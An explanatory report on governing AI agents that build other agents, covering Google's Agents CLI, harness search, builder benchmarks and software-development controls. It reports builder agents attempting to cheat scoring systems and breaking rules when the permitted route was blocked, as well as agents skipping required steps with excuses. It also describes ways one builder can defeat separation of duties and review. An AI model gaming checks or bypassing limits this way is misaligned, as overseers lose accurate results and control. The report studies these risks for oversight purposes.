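# Governing AI agents that build other agents

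## What does it mean for one agent to build another?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Because most of an agent is ordinary software, an agent that writes code can write another agent. In April 2026 Google released a set of commands for this. A person describes the agent they want in a sentence or two, and a coding agent writes it, tests it and deploys it on Google's cloud. Governing such work means deciding who may start it, what checks the new agent must pass before it runs, whose rules it follows and who is responsible for what it does. Organisations already have controls for software development, such as code review, sign-off before release, testers who did not write the code, and accounts that belong to a named person. They designed these controls for human developers, and it is unclear how many still work when the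 developer is a program.

### Model, harness and agent

A large language model (LLM) by itself turns text into more text. It cannot open a file, keep a record of yesterday's work or approve an expense claim. To do these things, it needs a harness, which is the code, instructions, tools and memory around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness composes a prompt, sends it to the model, runs any tool the answer calls for, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats these steps until the task is over.

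Shah and Kathrotia (2026) of Google, in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, split the harness into four parts. Context and state management selects what the model sees of the work so far. Agent control limits the number of turns, breaks repetitive loops and delegates parts of the task to helpers. The action interface turns the model's output into real commands and file edits. Verification and recovery runs tests when the agent tries to stop, and sends failures back for repair. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from these parts. Shah and Kathrotia cite comparisons in which the same model ran in several production harnesses, and the way it failed depended on the harness design rather than the model family. In one harness it quit before testing its work, and in another it repeated a failed command.

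An agent builds another agent, in the sense that matters here, by picking an existing model and writing the harness, not by training a model. The new agent's core can be short. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for writing agents, it consists of a model, an instruction, a list of tools and a wrapper. Google's *The Lifecycle* puts this at barely thirty lines of meaningful code. *Vibe Coding AI Agents*, a Google exercise, prints a complete example, a support agent for a shipping company. One model call labels each question "shipping" or "unrelated", and a Python function uses the label to pick a branch. A second model call answers shipping questions from a short list of prices and delivery times, and a fixed sentence declines the rest. A coding agent wrote the program from a person's one-paragraph description.

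The coding agent in that exercise is a builder agent, meaning an agent that writes, tests, changes or deploys another agent. The support agent is the built agent. A built agent that goes into service keeps running after the builder has finished.

### Three practices that share a name

People speak of agents building agents when they mean quite different things, and the differences show in what remains afterwards.

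In the simplest case, a person asks a coding agent to build another agent. Google Cloud's *Build an agent with ADK and Agents CLI in Agent Platform* walks through an example, a toy agent that shortens wordy text into caveman speech. Apart from some installation, the person just types requests in English to build the agent, write and run tests, and deploy it. The coding agent asks a few questions, then writes the specification, the code, the test cases and the grading criteria, runs the tests and deploys the new agent. The result is a service at a web address that people who had no part in making it can use.

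Harness search starts from an agent that already exists and looks for a better version of it automatically. Shah and Kathrotia describe a loop with four stages. A program runs the current harness on a batch of tasks and collects the failures that recur. It then has to decide whose fault they are. If the model named the right fix but the editing tool rejected the format, the harness is at fault; if the tools worked and every attempt still got the subject matter wrong, the limit lies in the model and the search leaves the harness alone. A coding model next proposes a patch, the program tries the patched harness on other tasks, and a version that passes goes into use. Formally, for a fixed model, the search looks for a harness *h* that solves

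maximise E[R] over *h*, subject to E[C] ≤ B and G(*h*, *h*₀) = 1.

R is a checker's verdict on a single run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and E is the average over tasks and runs. C is the number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) that the run uses, and B is the token budget. G compares the candidate with the starting harness *h*₀. It equals 1 only if the changed code actually executes and the candidate does no worse than *h*₀ on tasks held back from the search.

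A successful search makes a lasting change, but it doesn't always produce a visibly new agent. The patch may go straight into the default harness, so that an agent an organisation approved in March is a different agent in April under the same name. Other systems keep an archive of variants, or several harnesses with a small program that picks one for each task. In some systems the agent diagnoses and patches its own harness, so the builder and the built agent are the same. Search can also be part of commissioned work. For example, Google's tool includes a command, `eval optimize`, that automatically tunes a new agent's prompts against its test data.

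A running agent may start a sub-agent for part of its own task, such as searching a large set of files while the main agent carries on. This usually leaves no new agent behind, because the sub-agent ends with the subtask. Google also uses "sub-agent" for specialists that a builder writes into an agent from the start, each with its own small set of tools, under an orchestrator that routes work among them. Those last as long as the built agent does, because they are part of its code. A running agent with a terminal and the right cloud credentials could also easily put a permanent service online in the middle of another job, because Google's deployment command is an ordinary terminal command. Whether a helper keeps running after the task ends therefore matters more for governance than whether it is called a sub-agent.

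### From request to running service in Google's Agents CLI

Commissioned work is the practice that companies can now buy as a product, and Google documents its version in enough detail to follow. Cheung, Ippolito and Secchi announced it on 22 April 2026 in *Agents CLI in Agent Platform*. A command-line interface (CLI) is a program operated by typed commands; this one is mainly for coding agents, although people can type the commands too. The agent that does the building can come from another company, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Cheung and colleagues promise a path to production in "hours, not weeks", but that claim needs separate evidence. The documentation shows how Google intends the tool to work, not how customers use it, and other vendors may order or safeguard the steps differently.

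Setup installs seven "skills" in the coding agent. Google's *Skills Reference* defines these as context files, meaning written guidance that the coding agent loads when it reaches a given phase. After setup, the user requests an agent. The launch post's example is an expense agent for business travel that should "auto-approve expenses under $50" and pass to a person anything over $50 or anything that might look "out of the norm".

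Google's workflow skill instructs the builder to ask, before writing any code, what problem the agent will solve, which outside data and services it needs, what it must not do and where it should run. The builder must then write the answers into a specification file and get the person's approval. The skill warns that "Agents routinely skip steps with plausible-sounding excuses" and lists examples in a table, the first being that the request was already clear enough. In the launch post's example, however, the builder goes directly from request to project "using automatic defaults".

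`agents-cli create finance-agent` scaffolds the project by creating a standard set of files for the builder to fill in. The full version has about 72 files: agent code, tests, descriptions of the cloud resources, deployment settings, and the configuration of an automatic pipeline for later changes. The builder then edits the file that defines the agent.

`agents-cli eval run` puts the agent through a set of test cases. Google's *Agents CLI in Agent Platform*, a hands-on lab with the same title as the launch post, scores each case in two ways. One score requires the agent's tool calls and their arguments to match an expected list exactly. The other comes from a language model that grades the final answer against written criteria, and the average must reach 0.8. Google wants both because an invented answer can read well, and a correct tool call can still end in a useless reply. Google's *Development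 Guide* advises expecting five to ten or more rounds of testing and fixing. The builder can also write the test cases. In Google's *Vibecode an ADK 2.0 Ambient Agent with Antigravity and agents CLI*, a lab that builds a version of the expense agent, the person tells the builder to invent five scenarios, write a script that stands in for the human approver, and configure the grading model.

The launch post next lists `agents-cli infra single-project`, described there as provisioning the production infrastructure. According to Google's *CLI Reference*, the command is optional and only displays a plan unless the user adds `--apply`. It is partly meant to give the agent a dedicated service account (the identity under which a program acts in the cloud). Without it, the agent still deploys and works, but on default settings that include a default service account, so it has whatever permissions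 that account carries.

The command `agents-cli deploy` sends the agent to the cloud. Google's *Deploy an ADK agent to Agent Runtime using Agents CLI* takes the expense agent through this step. The builder first does a dry run that changes nothing, then uploads the agent and waits five to ten minutes for a live address. The agent then keeps running even when the developer closes the laptop. Deployment makes the code an actor in the company's systems, and Google's deployment skill treats it as such: "Never run agents-cli deploy without explicit human approval". But this rule is only an instruction in a file that the builder reads. The same skill tells builders that haven't named a cloud project to turn off the tool's question confirming which one to use, because they usually run in a mode where they can't answer prompts. Google has a firmer control for teams that set up the full release pipeline,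 requiring manual approval before an agent moves from staging, a rehearsal copy of the real environment, to production.

`agents-cli publish gemini-enterprise` lists the deployed agent in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI application, where employees and other agents can find it. This step is also optional, but an agent deployed to Google's managed service enters a company-wide registry automatically, so an organisation can at least count such agents without relying on anyone to report them.

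By July, Google was showing coding agents that also set up the safeguards for the agents they built. *Automate your agent development lifecycle using any coding agent* (Saboo and Nigam, 2026) describes building an agent that compares what semiconductor companies tell the press with what they file with the US securities regulator. A person types prompts, and the coding agent produces the commands and code at every stage. It gives the new agent its own identity with limited permissions, restricts it to a short list of websites, adds a filter that screens inputs and outputs for planted instructions, and writes tests that fail the agent if its claims lack a source. Previously, a security team might have done some of this work, or at least checked it.

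In their tutorial, Saboo and Nigam set up, build, deploy, govern, evaluate and then publish the agent, so it is live before it has its own identity, filter or formal tests. In *The Lifecycle*, Google puts evaluation before every deployment. The tutorial's agent can do limited harm before the checks, because it only reads press releases and writes a weekly briefing, and business users don't get it until it is published. The same order would be a worse idea for an agent that approves payments, and a reader who learns the process from the tutorial may well copy the order along with the prompts.

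### Following the $50 rule

The expense agent is a useful example because its rule is simple. Suppose a company lets travel claims under $50 through without a manager's signature. To have any effect, that rule must pass from the company's policy into an employee's prompt, then into the builder's code, then into the built agent's instructions, and finally to the tool that pays the money. "Policy chain" is a working term for this path, not an established one. If the built agent starts sub-agents, the chain extends to them, and so does the question of whether each handover passes on less authority than the last, a property known as attenuation.

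The rule begins to change when the employee writes it into a prompt. Google's example covers claims under $50 and claims over $50, but not claims of exactly $50. This mistake is easy to make, and Oracle's *Tutorial* on adding human approval to an agent has the same gap, with only "less than" and "more than" $50. A builder has to fill the gap, and may do so without mentioning it. The phrase "out of the norm" leaves the builder far more to decide. A finance department could have a list in mind (duplicate receipts, weekend dinners, a hotel in a city with no meeting), but the builder won't have it unless the employee knows the list and types it in.

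Next, the builder has to write the rule either as a comparison in code, which produces the same result every time, or as a sentence in the built agent's instructions, which a model interprets for each claim. The lab mentioned above raises the limit to $100 and leaves the builder no choice. Its prompt specifies Python code for the threshold and the routing, adding that "the model is only there for the risk judgment". It also closes the gap at the boundary by sending claims of $100 or more to a person. This design is much sturdier, but it has a drawback that the lab does not discuss. Claims below the limit pass with no model involved, so nothing in the agent checks whether a $90 claim looks odd, and the "out of the norm" half of the April request is gone. A $300 dinner split into four claims of $75 would go through. The agent also screens only the larger claims for personal data and planted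 instructions.

If the builder writes the rule as a sentence instead, it works only when the model complies. *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval* (2026), a developer's walk-through of ADK, notes that telling an agent to stop and get human input does not guarantee that it will stop. It then tries an ADK feature that makes a step wait for approval from outside the agent's workflow. For the expense agent, a manager would give that approval. In Google's *Vibecode and Deploy a Frontend for an ADK agent*, the builder makes a dashboard where managers decide on the claims that the agent has paused.

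Tests along the way catch only some of these changes. After deployment, Google has the builder try the $100 version with a claim of $50 and a claim of $150. Both tests would pass even if the builder had set the limit at $60 or $140, or had confused "$100 or more" with "more than $100".

The payment tool comes last. Google's labs don't include one, so their expense agent only records a decision. In a real company, some tool will release the money. If it accepts any amount the agent sends, the $50 rule depends entirely on the prompt, the code and the instructions before it. If the tool rejects larger sums that lack a manager's recorded approval, an earlier error can still produce a wrong decision about a $400 claim, but it can't cause the claim to be paid.

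## How quickly and how well can agents build agents?

### Claims of time saved

Cheung and colleagues promise "hours, not weeks" with Google's Agents CLI and write that getting from a prototype to a secure service "shouldn't take 70 days". They don't say where the 70 days come from, or how much of that time is spent writing code rather than waiting for other people. In its hands-on lab for the tool, Google promises a live agent in under an hour. The example is a customer support agent whose custom tools look up the weather and the time, so the hour includes no work on a company's own data and no security review.

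In *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, GitHub researcher McGoffin (2026) describes a project to automate part of a research job: reading long logs of how coding agents behaved on tests. Five people new to the project (four, according to a later passage in the post) joined, using GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. In under three days, the group made 11 new agents, adding 28,858 lines of code and deleting 2,884.

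The three days don't include much of the preparation. McGoffin spent most of the project's time reorganising code, writing documentation and adding tests so that coding agents could navigate the codebase. The new agents are also internal tools for the researchers who made them, and a mistake in a log analysis does less harm than a mistake in a payment. A person still had to review the changes at the end, which took a lot of reading because there were nearly 10,000 new lines a day.

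One of these reports is by a vendor about its own product, and the other is by an employee of a company that sells the tool he used. Neither has a comparison group. A proper measurement would have similar teams build the same agent, some with builder agents and some without, and time each team until release. The independent benchmarks described below instead give a builder agent a fixed number of hours and score what it produces, so they measure how good a quickly built agent is and only indirectly indicate how much time the builder saved.

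### The Meta-Agent Challenge

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, published one of these tests in June. They gave a coding agent a workspace, a deadline and some practice problems, and told it to write another agent that would do well on problems it couldn't see. Formally, a builder *M* looks for the program *A*\* that solves

*A*\* = arg max Score(*A*, D_test) over *A* ∈ 𝒜,

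subject to Time_dev(*M*) ≤ T_dev, Cost(*M*) ≤ R_dev, Time_test(*A*) ≤ T_test and Cost(*A*) ≤ R_test.

Here 𝒜 is the set of all programs that fit the scoring system's interface, and D_test is the test set. The first two limits cap the builder's time and model use during development, and the other two cap the built agent's time and model use during the test. Because D_test is hidden from the builder, it can't solve the problem directly. It can only try versions on a separate development set, and improvements there may not carry over to D_test.

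The challenge covers five domains: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming, fixing bugs in real code repositories, and long jobs in a computer terminal. Builders had 12 hours for each of the first three and 24 hours for each of the last two. They worked in one container (an isolated software environment), while a second held the answers, ran each submitted agent, enforced the limits on model use, and returned only scores and similar feedback. The test set opened only after the building time ended.

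Lu and colleagues also fixed which model the built agent used. It was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in the first three domains and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two. A strong builder therefore had to write a harness that got more out of a weaker model, and couldn't win by being good at mathematics itself.

For bug fixing and terminal work, the human-made baselines were two established agents, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. For the other three domains, the only baseline Lu and colleagues describe is a minimal agent with standard prompts and no tuning. This "human baseline" appears rather easy to beat, which makes the builders' results look worse.

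Of 39 combinations of builder and domain, five beat the human average:

| Domain | Builder's model | Built agents, mean ± standard deviation | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.783 ± 0.017 | 0.733 ± 0.029 |
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.744 ± 0.054 | 0.733 ± 0.029 |
| Competitive programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.557 ± 0.043 | 0.555 ± 0.011 |
| Terminal work | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.393 ± 0.034 | 0.326 ± 0.019 |
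| Terminal work | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.345 ± 0.028 | 0.326 ± 0.019 |

Opus 4.6 won both times by less than one extra problem on the test. The wins by Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics and Opus 4.7 in terminal work are much more convincing, since all three agents that each model built beat all three baseline runs. The count of five wins depends on comparing against Terminus-2, the better of the two engineered agents. Against OpenHands, seven combinations would have won, including Opus 4.7 at fixing bugs.

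The builders were also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues ran each combination three times, and the standard deviation was above 0.1 for a third of the combinations. No human baseline had a standard deviation above 0.053. GPT-5.4 built three bug-fixing agents, which solved 50%, 17% and 7% of the test problems. Sonnet 4.6 built two science agents that answered more than half the questions correctly and another that scored zero. Several of the zeros in the study came from agents that didn't save their answers as they worked and had nothing to submit when time ran out.

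This comparison is a bit unfair to the builders. Each human baseline is a finished program that Lu and colleagues ran three times, whereas each builder started from scratch every time. Three human developers working separately would also produce agents of different quality. But the spread in quality matters to a company that commissions one agent, because it can't infer much about that agent from the builder's average.

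More testing during development did not predict a better result. The better builders waited longer between calls to the scoring system and worked longer overall. The best agents they wrote were simple. In mathematics and science, for example, the top designs asked the model the same question several times and took a majority vote. Weaker builders often settled on their first design and spent the remaining time fixing small faults in it.

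Lu and colleagues had a separate agent audit each run afterwards. It flagged five of the 117 runs for attempted cheating, and most of those five were by GPT-5.3-Codex. None of the attempts improved results on the hidden test, because the containers stayed separate.

To check that the auditor worked, the researchers needed runs in which cheating was likely. When they told models to attack the scoring system, the models refused almost every time. So they withheld the key that the built agent needed to call its model, which made the builder's task nearly impossible to complete legitimately. The builder broke the rules in seven of eight trials, and one trial produced a valid agent anyway. A human annotator agreed with the auditor on all eight.

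There were only eight trials, and the setup was artificial. Still, a model's refusal to cheat when asked seems to be a poor guide to what it does when the permitted route is blocked. Missing credentials are common in companies, and a builder working overnight may well run into this problem with nobody around to ask.

### Automated harness design

Lu and colleagues let each builder choose its own method. Other researchers give the builder a method, usually a form of harness search, which is a loop of testing, diagnosing and patching. The average results with these methods look better than the June results, but the inventors of a method usually run the comparison themselves.

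*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of an agent's recurring failures, each with its status and a history of attempted repairs. In every round, a model picks a few failures from the list, chooses an earlier version of the agent to start from and changes at most three parts of the harness. After ten rounds, the resulting agents averaged 78.4 across five simulated environments, including customer service and web shopping, while a hand-designed agent averaged 52.2.

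Four rival automated methods had the same tasks and budgets, and two of them did worse than the handmade agent, averaging 40.0 and 20.4. On the customer service tasks, all four did worse in the main comparison, so automation alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. The handmade agent that ADIAS beat was a reasonable default, a standard design with a memory added. A specialist who tuned an agent for each environment might do better.

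Experience helps the builder too. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new harness for every task, for three other models to use. The three models averaged 51.4% in the plain environment and 56.4% with the harnesses. The average rose to 65.3% when the builder had first practised on a tenth of the tasks and written down design principles for itself. Without those principles, the custom harnesses lowered the score in one of the six pairings of model and benchmark, from 54.1% to 50.3%.

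The largest claimed cost saving is in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle describes agents that are 90% cheaper. The saving comes from running the agent, not building it. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and watching stock levels. For each pairing of model and task, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for a harness that suited the small model, on a budget of $20 per search. The baseline was Gemini 3.1 Pro doing the task itself in a generic harness.

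Sixteen of the 21 pairings improved significantly, and seven caught up with the large model. The best small model, Gemma 4 26B, went from an average of 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini scored 89.7%, so Gemma reached 89% of its performance, at 4% of the cost. In one task, which resembles the expense agent's, the agent reviews budget requests against a company's limits. Gemma's score on that task rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%, and the cost per task fell from 22 cents to under 2. The search had removed tools the agent didn't need, written the procedure as fixed steps and added a check to stop the agent from sending the same message twice.

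The gains depended on how repetitive the work was. When Yang and colleagues made the cases in two tasks more varied, accuracy with the adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The weakest of the three models averaged only 25.0% even after the search. Yang and colleagues calculate that the $20 pays for itself after 13 runs on average, but they ran three searches for each pairing and kept the best. Counting all three raises the figure to about 39 runs, which is still very few for a routine task.

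A harness that suits one small model often doesn't suit another, so Yang and colleagues advise repeating the search whenever the model changes. At $20 a search, a company can easily afford that, but each new harness raises the question of whether it must be approved again.

### How far newer models have overtaken the June results

The newest models in the Meta-Agent Challenge were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the gains from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggest that the study's figures would date quickly. Agents built by Opus 4.7 scored an average of 0.609 in bug fixing, up from 0.443 for those built by Opus 4.6, and 0.393 in terminal work, up from 0.262. On the terminal tasks, Opus 4.7 also finished in 46% less time.

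*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the June picture is out of date. It gave 11 agents six jobs from AI development and compared the results with mature software that people had built. One job was to write a harness for a coding agent in six hours, without internet access and with only Python's standard library. The baseline was Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-made baseline on all six jobs. It was running in Claude Code, so in six hours it wrote a harness at least as good, on the benchmark's tasks, as the one it was using.

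Those tasks involved either fixing bugs or writing low-level code for graphics processors. Claude Code has to serve all kinds of programmers, which puts it at a disadvantage against a harness written for only those two kinds of work. The other ten agents were far behind Opus 5.5, averaging 0.60 on the benchmark's overall index compared with its 1.25. A company that reads about the best result may well be using one of the weaker agents.

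Results are weaker when the builder has to find out what the customer wants. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business user who describes a task broadly and gives details only when the builder asks. The seven tasks include checking suppliers' invoices against contracts and handling bank customers' requests. Each model builds three agents per task. Each test case receives the lowest of the three agents' scores, and a single unusable agent reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This measure is harsh, but it suits a buyer who needs every agent to work.

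Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.1% in Claude Code. In the researchers' own harness, which allowed three hours per build, it scored 55.7%, and the slightly older Opus 4.8 scored 39.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5's results in Claude Code varied widely by task, from 82% on invoices to 24% on banking.

Opus 5 drew out only 65% of the requirements it needed from the simulated user. For the expense agent, the missing requirements could easily include the finance department's list of what counts as "out of the norm". The builders' own tests didn't reveal such gaps. In 13 builds by Opus 4.8, the builder's score for its own agent rose by an average of 16.9 points during development, while the score on the hidden test rose by 3.2.

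As *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) points out, most earlier methods for automated design start from a fully specified task and a scoring system that the builder can consult at will. Few companies have either when they ask for a new agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) instead gives coding agents users' requests in ordinary language, and tests whether they can create, modify and optimise agents to match.

There is less evidence on whether newer builders are more consistent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports three separate searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, each starting from a 49-line harness. The final scores were 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2, a far smaller spread than in June. But each score is an average over five benchmarks, which reduces the variation. A sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also ended with a worse harness than it started with. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's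 gains from improving harnesses ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across tasks, even though it worked in Codex each time.

These benchmarks use different tasks and baselines, so their results can't be used to quantify the progress since June. The finding that builders rarely match human work no longer holds for the strongest model on tasks with a clear score, though it still describes most other models reasonably well. Even the best builders are unreliable when they have to build business agents from vague requirements.

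### Why faster building puts pressure on approval

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, which matches Google's 70 days, with eight weeks for building and two for approval. These figures are illustrative. If a builder agent makes the building 20 times faster, it takes 0.4 weeks, or two working days, and the whole project takes 2.4 weeks. Approval still takes two weeks, but its share of the total grows from 20% to 83%.

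The project as a whole is only about four times faster, and a better builder would hardly change that because approval takes most of the remaining time. Doubling the building speed again would save one working day, while halving the approval time would save a week. Even if building took no time, the project would still need two weeks, so it can't become more than five times faster unless approval changes.

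The number of agents also puts pressure on approvers. At the old speed, a team finished an agent every eight weeks, and its approvers spent two weeks on each one. At the new speed, the team could finish 25 agents in ten weeks. If the approvers still take them one at a time, by then they will have cleared four and be reviewing a fifth, with 20 waiting. The company can pay for more approvers or shorten each approval.

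Shortening the approval process does no harm if most of the two weeks is spent waiting for a monthly meeting. But if approvers spend the time reading code and trying out the agent, a shorter process means fewer checks, and the benchmarks suggest that these agents need them. An approver who has seen good work from a builder may be tempted to approve its next agent without checking it. In June, an approver who did this after seeing GPT-5.4's good bug fixer, which solved half of its test problems, would have approved another from the same builder that solved 7%.

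## What do existing controls assume about developers?

Past work is usually a good reason to trust a developer. Someone who wrote careful code last month will probably do so again this month, and someone whose mistake took the website down will probably check twice before the next release. Controls on software changes depend on many such expectations about people, but seldom state them because until recently nearly every developer was a person.

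Three texts show what the controls look like today. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft set of recommended practices from NIST, the US standards agency. The project's web page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1 as final in August 2026. SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for protecting software from tampering, grades the handling of source code from Level 1 to Level 4. Both are voluntary for private companies, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) binds companies that store, process or transmit card data.

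### What each control is for

The most familiar control is review by someone other than the author. *Practice #12*, UC Davis' guidance for its programmers, gives the usual reasons: developers forget or misunderstand security requirements, and time pressure encourages shortcuts. Booth and colleagues distinguish code review, in which a person looks directly at the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for faults. They let each organisation choose either or both.

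The card standard is stricter about who reviews code. The reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know secure coding, according to the text in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* repeats this almost word for word. But the rule covers only manual reviews, and WithPCI also reproduces guidance that allows automated ones. A company that replaces its human reviewers with scanning tools can therefore still follow NIST's framework and, on this point, the card standard.

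At Level 4, SLSA requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code that a team releases from, and it defines a trusted person as a human. If the author edits the code during the review, the reviewers must review those edits too.

After a reviewer judges whether the code is sound, an approver decides whether the company should run it and answers for that decision. Under the card standard, management must approve manually reviewed changes before release. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that a person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A change approved this way passes through at least three people.

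Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not approve it. It catches honest mistakes, and a developer who wants to route a payment to a friend needs an accomplice. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* gives the payment card standard's version, which separates roles in production (the live systems) from roles in pre-production environments. Small teams may combine roles if they add other procedural controls. An early SLSA draft, *source requirements*, describes the benefit as forcing an attacker to take over two people's accounts instead of one.

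When accounts are named, an investigator knows whom to ask. Booth and colleagues recommend tracing every code change to an individual account and giving access only to authorised people, tools and services. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions its work requires.

Staged testing keeps faults away from most users. Booth and colleagues recommend separate environments for development, testing and production, followed by a gradual, reversible release. They add that an organisation must list its environments before it can secure them properly.

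Build provenance is a record of where a piece of software came from, including who contributed, what process they used and which versions came before. From Level 2, SLSA requires the code hosting system to create a tamper-resistant record of this kind for each new version at the time of the change. Audit logs cover other actions, such as logging in to a build server or approving an exception to a rule.

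Finally, Booth and colleagues recommend training for each role, measuring whether it works, and having people confirm that they understand and accept changes to their duties. The framework's training tasks contain no penalties, but employers have their own, and a developer who keeps skipping review can lose access, a promotion or a job.

### The assumptions behind the controls

None of these texts lists what it assumes about developers, so the middle column below is an interpretation.

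| Control | What it assumes about the developer | What changes when the author is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review by someone else | Writes at a pace a colleague can follow, and makes different mistakes from the reviewer | Code arrives faster, and a reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the author |
| Change approval | Produces work of fairly steady quality | Quality can vary widely between runs, and an automatic search can alter an agent after its approval |
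| Separation of duties | Does one job, and needs an accomplice to get round the rule | One person's builder can write, test and deploy |
| Named accounts with least privilege | Is one lasting individual with one account | Agents can borrow accounts, and the model behind an account can change |
| Staged testing | Uses few enough environments for the company to list | A builder can create environments and services with a few commands |
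| Build provenance | Has an identity that a record can capture | A name is no longer enough; the record also needs the model, harness and prompt |
| Audit logs | Can explain an entry afterwards | Logs can be fuller, but the agent's explanation may not match how it reached the action |
| Training backed by sanctions | Remembers past incidents and has something to lose | Lessons last only if the harness supplies them, and dismissal has no force |

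Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to check. A company might have a second agent review the first agent's code, and choose a model from another vendor so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The comparison used general benchmarks, so the figure for code review could be quite different, but it suggests that a second model is a weaker check than an independent reviewer would be.

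Barrak studied a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Human reviewers share errors too, especially if they trained together or work in the same team. A company can usually find a reviewer with a different background, but it knows much less about how two models differ.

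Agents have some advantages over human programmers in remembering lessons. A model depends on its harness for memory, but a company can add the lesson from an outage to its builder agents' instructions that afternoon, and every builder that loads the file will have it the next morning. Training 200 programmers takes longer, and some will forget. Testing whether the lesson worked is also easier with agents, because an agent can repeat the same exercise a hundred times. The weakness is that agents don't always follow their instructions. Google's own guidance for builders warns that agents skip steps and make excuses.

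Sanctions have no such substitute. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, so any penalty has to fall on a person. The penalty gives that person a reason to check the builder's work, but it is fair, and probably effective, only if they have the time and skill to find the fault.

SLSA has a category for software that changes code, the "trusted robot". An organisation authorises it to act in explicitly defined contexts, and SLSA requires that nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a tool that updates the outside software components a project relies on. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from two-person review.

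An employee can change what a builder agent writes by typing a different prompt, which nobody can do to Dependabot in the same way. This weakens the argument a company could make that its builder qualifies because no single employee can alter the builder's own code. "Build whatever agent a colleague asks for" also isn't much of a defined context. A permanent exemption makes sense for a tool that does the same narrow job every day, but for a builder it would remove human review from the changes that need it.

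### One employee's account in three jobs

The expense agent shows how separation of duties can fail without anybody breaking a rule. Suppose a finance employee runs a coding agent on a laptop, using the employee's own account. If the coding agent builds the expense agent, writes its tests and deploys it, one account has acted as author, tester and deployer.

The card standard would apply if the agent handled card data, for example by matching receipts to company card payments. A company that follows the rule on production roles wouldn't let the employee's account deploy anything to production, so the builder's last command would fail. The old control works in this case because it limits the account, regardless of who typed the command.

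A company might meet the rule by creating a second account for deployments and letting the builder use it after the tests pass. The log would then show the employee's account making the change and the deployment account releasing it. These look like separate roles, but one builder, following one person's prompt, controls both accounts.

Adding a second person may not help. A colleague who has 20 agents to review could ask a coding agent whether the code looks right, read its short reply and click "approve". If the builder submitted the code under the employee's name, the record shows a human author and a human reviewer, which is enough for SLSA Level 4, even though neither of them has read the line that sets the limit.

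SLSA's rule also requires an extra review when a team accurately records an agent as the author, which gives busy teams a reason to leave the agent's name off. If the builder has its own account, the author isn't a trusted person, so two people have to review the change. The employee who requested it can be one of them. If the builder uses the employee's account, the employee counts as the author and one colleague's review is enough.

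Even a careful reviewer can miss an error if all the information comes from the builder. Suppose the builder misreads the company's travel policy and writes a limit of $60 into the specification. The code and the tests then also use $60, so a reviewer who compares the code with the specification will find nothing wrong. Checking the specification against the travel policy itself would quickly reveal the mistake.

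The people who check the agent need their own source for the rule. For the expense agent, someone in finance who knows the policy could write test claims for $49.99, $50 and $50.01, with the correct decision for each, before the builder starts. The builder's account could propose changes but not approve or deploy them. A firm with three employees may not have enough people for every role, but it can usually write the three test claims. Whether a builder's own tests deserve any trust depends on evidence about how builders behave.

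### Controls that work whoever wrote the code

Several of the older controls in the table are still useful when agents write the code, because they hardly depend on the author. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) without an internet connection keeps a program offline whether a person or an agent wrote it. Limits on an account's permissions and a payment tool's check for a manager's approval also apply regardless of who wrote the program.

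Some established practices suit agents better than people. Booth and colleagues recommend minimizing direct human access to build systems and automating security checks to make them more consistent. At companies that took this advice, software already performs many checks that once depended on people's habits, and an agent that builds other agents has to pass the same checks as everyone else.

The same applies to a code history that nobody can rewrite. SLSA requires one from Level 2, with a narrow exception for removing material for legal or privacy reasons. A builder that makes a bad change can add another change on top, but it can't erase the first. This assumes the builder lacks an administrator's permissions. SLSA defines an administrator as a human, but an agent running under an administrator's account would have the same powers.

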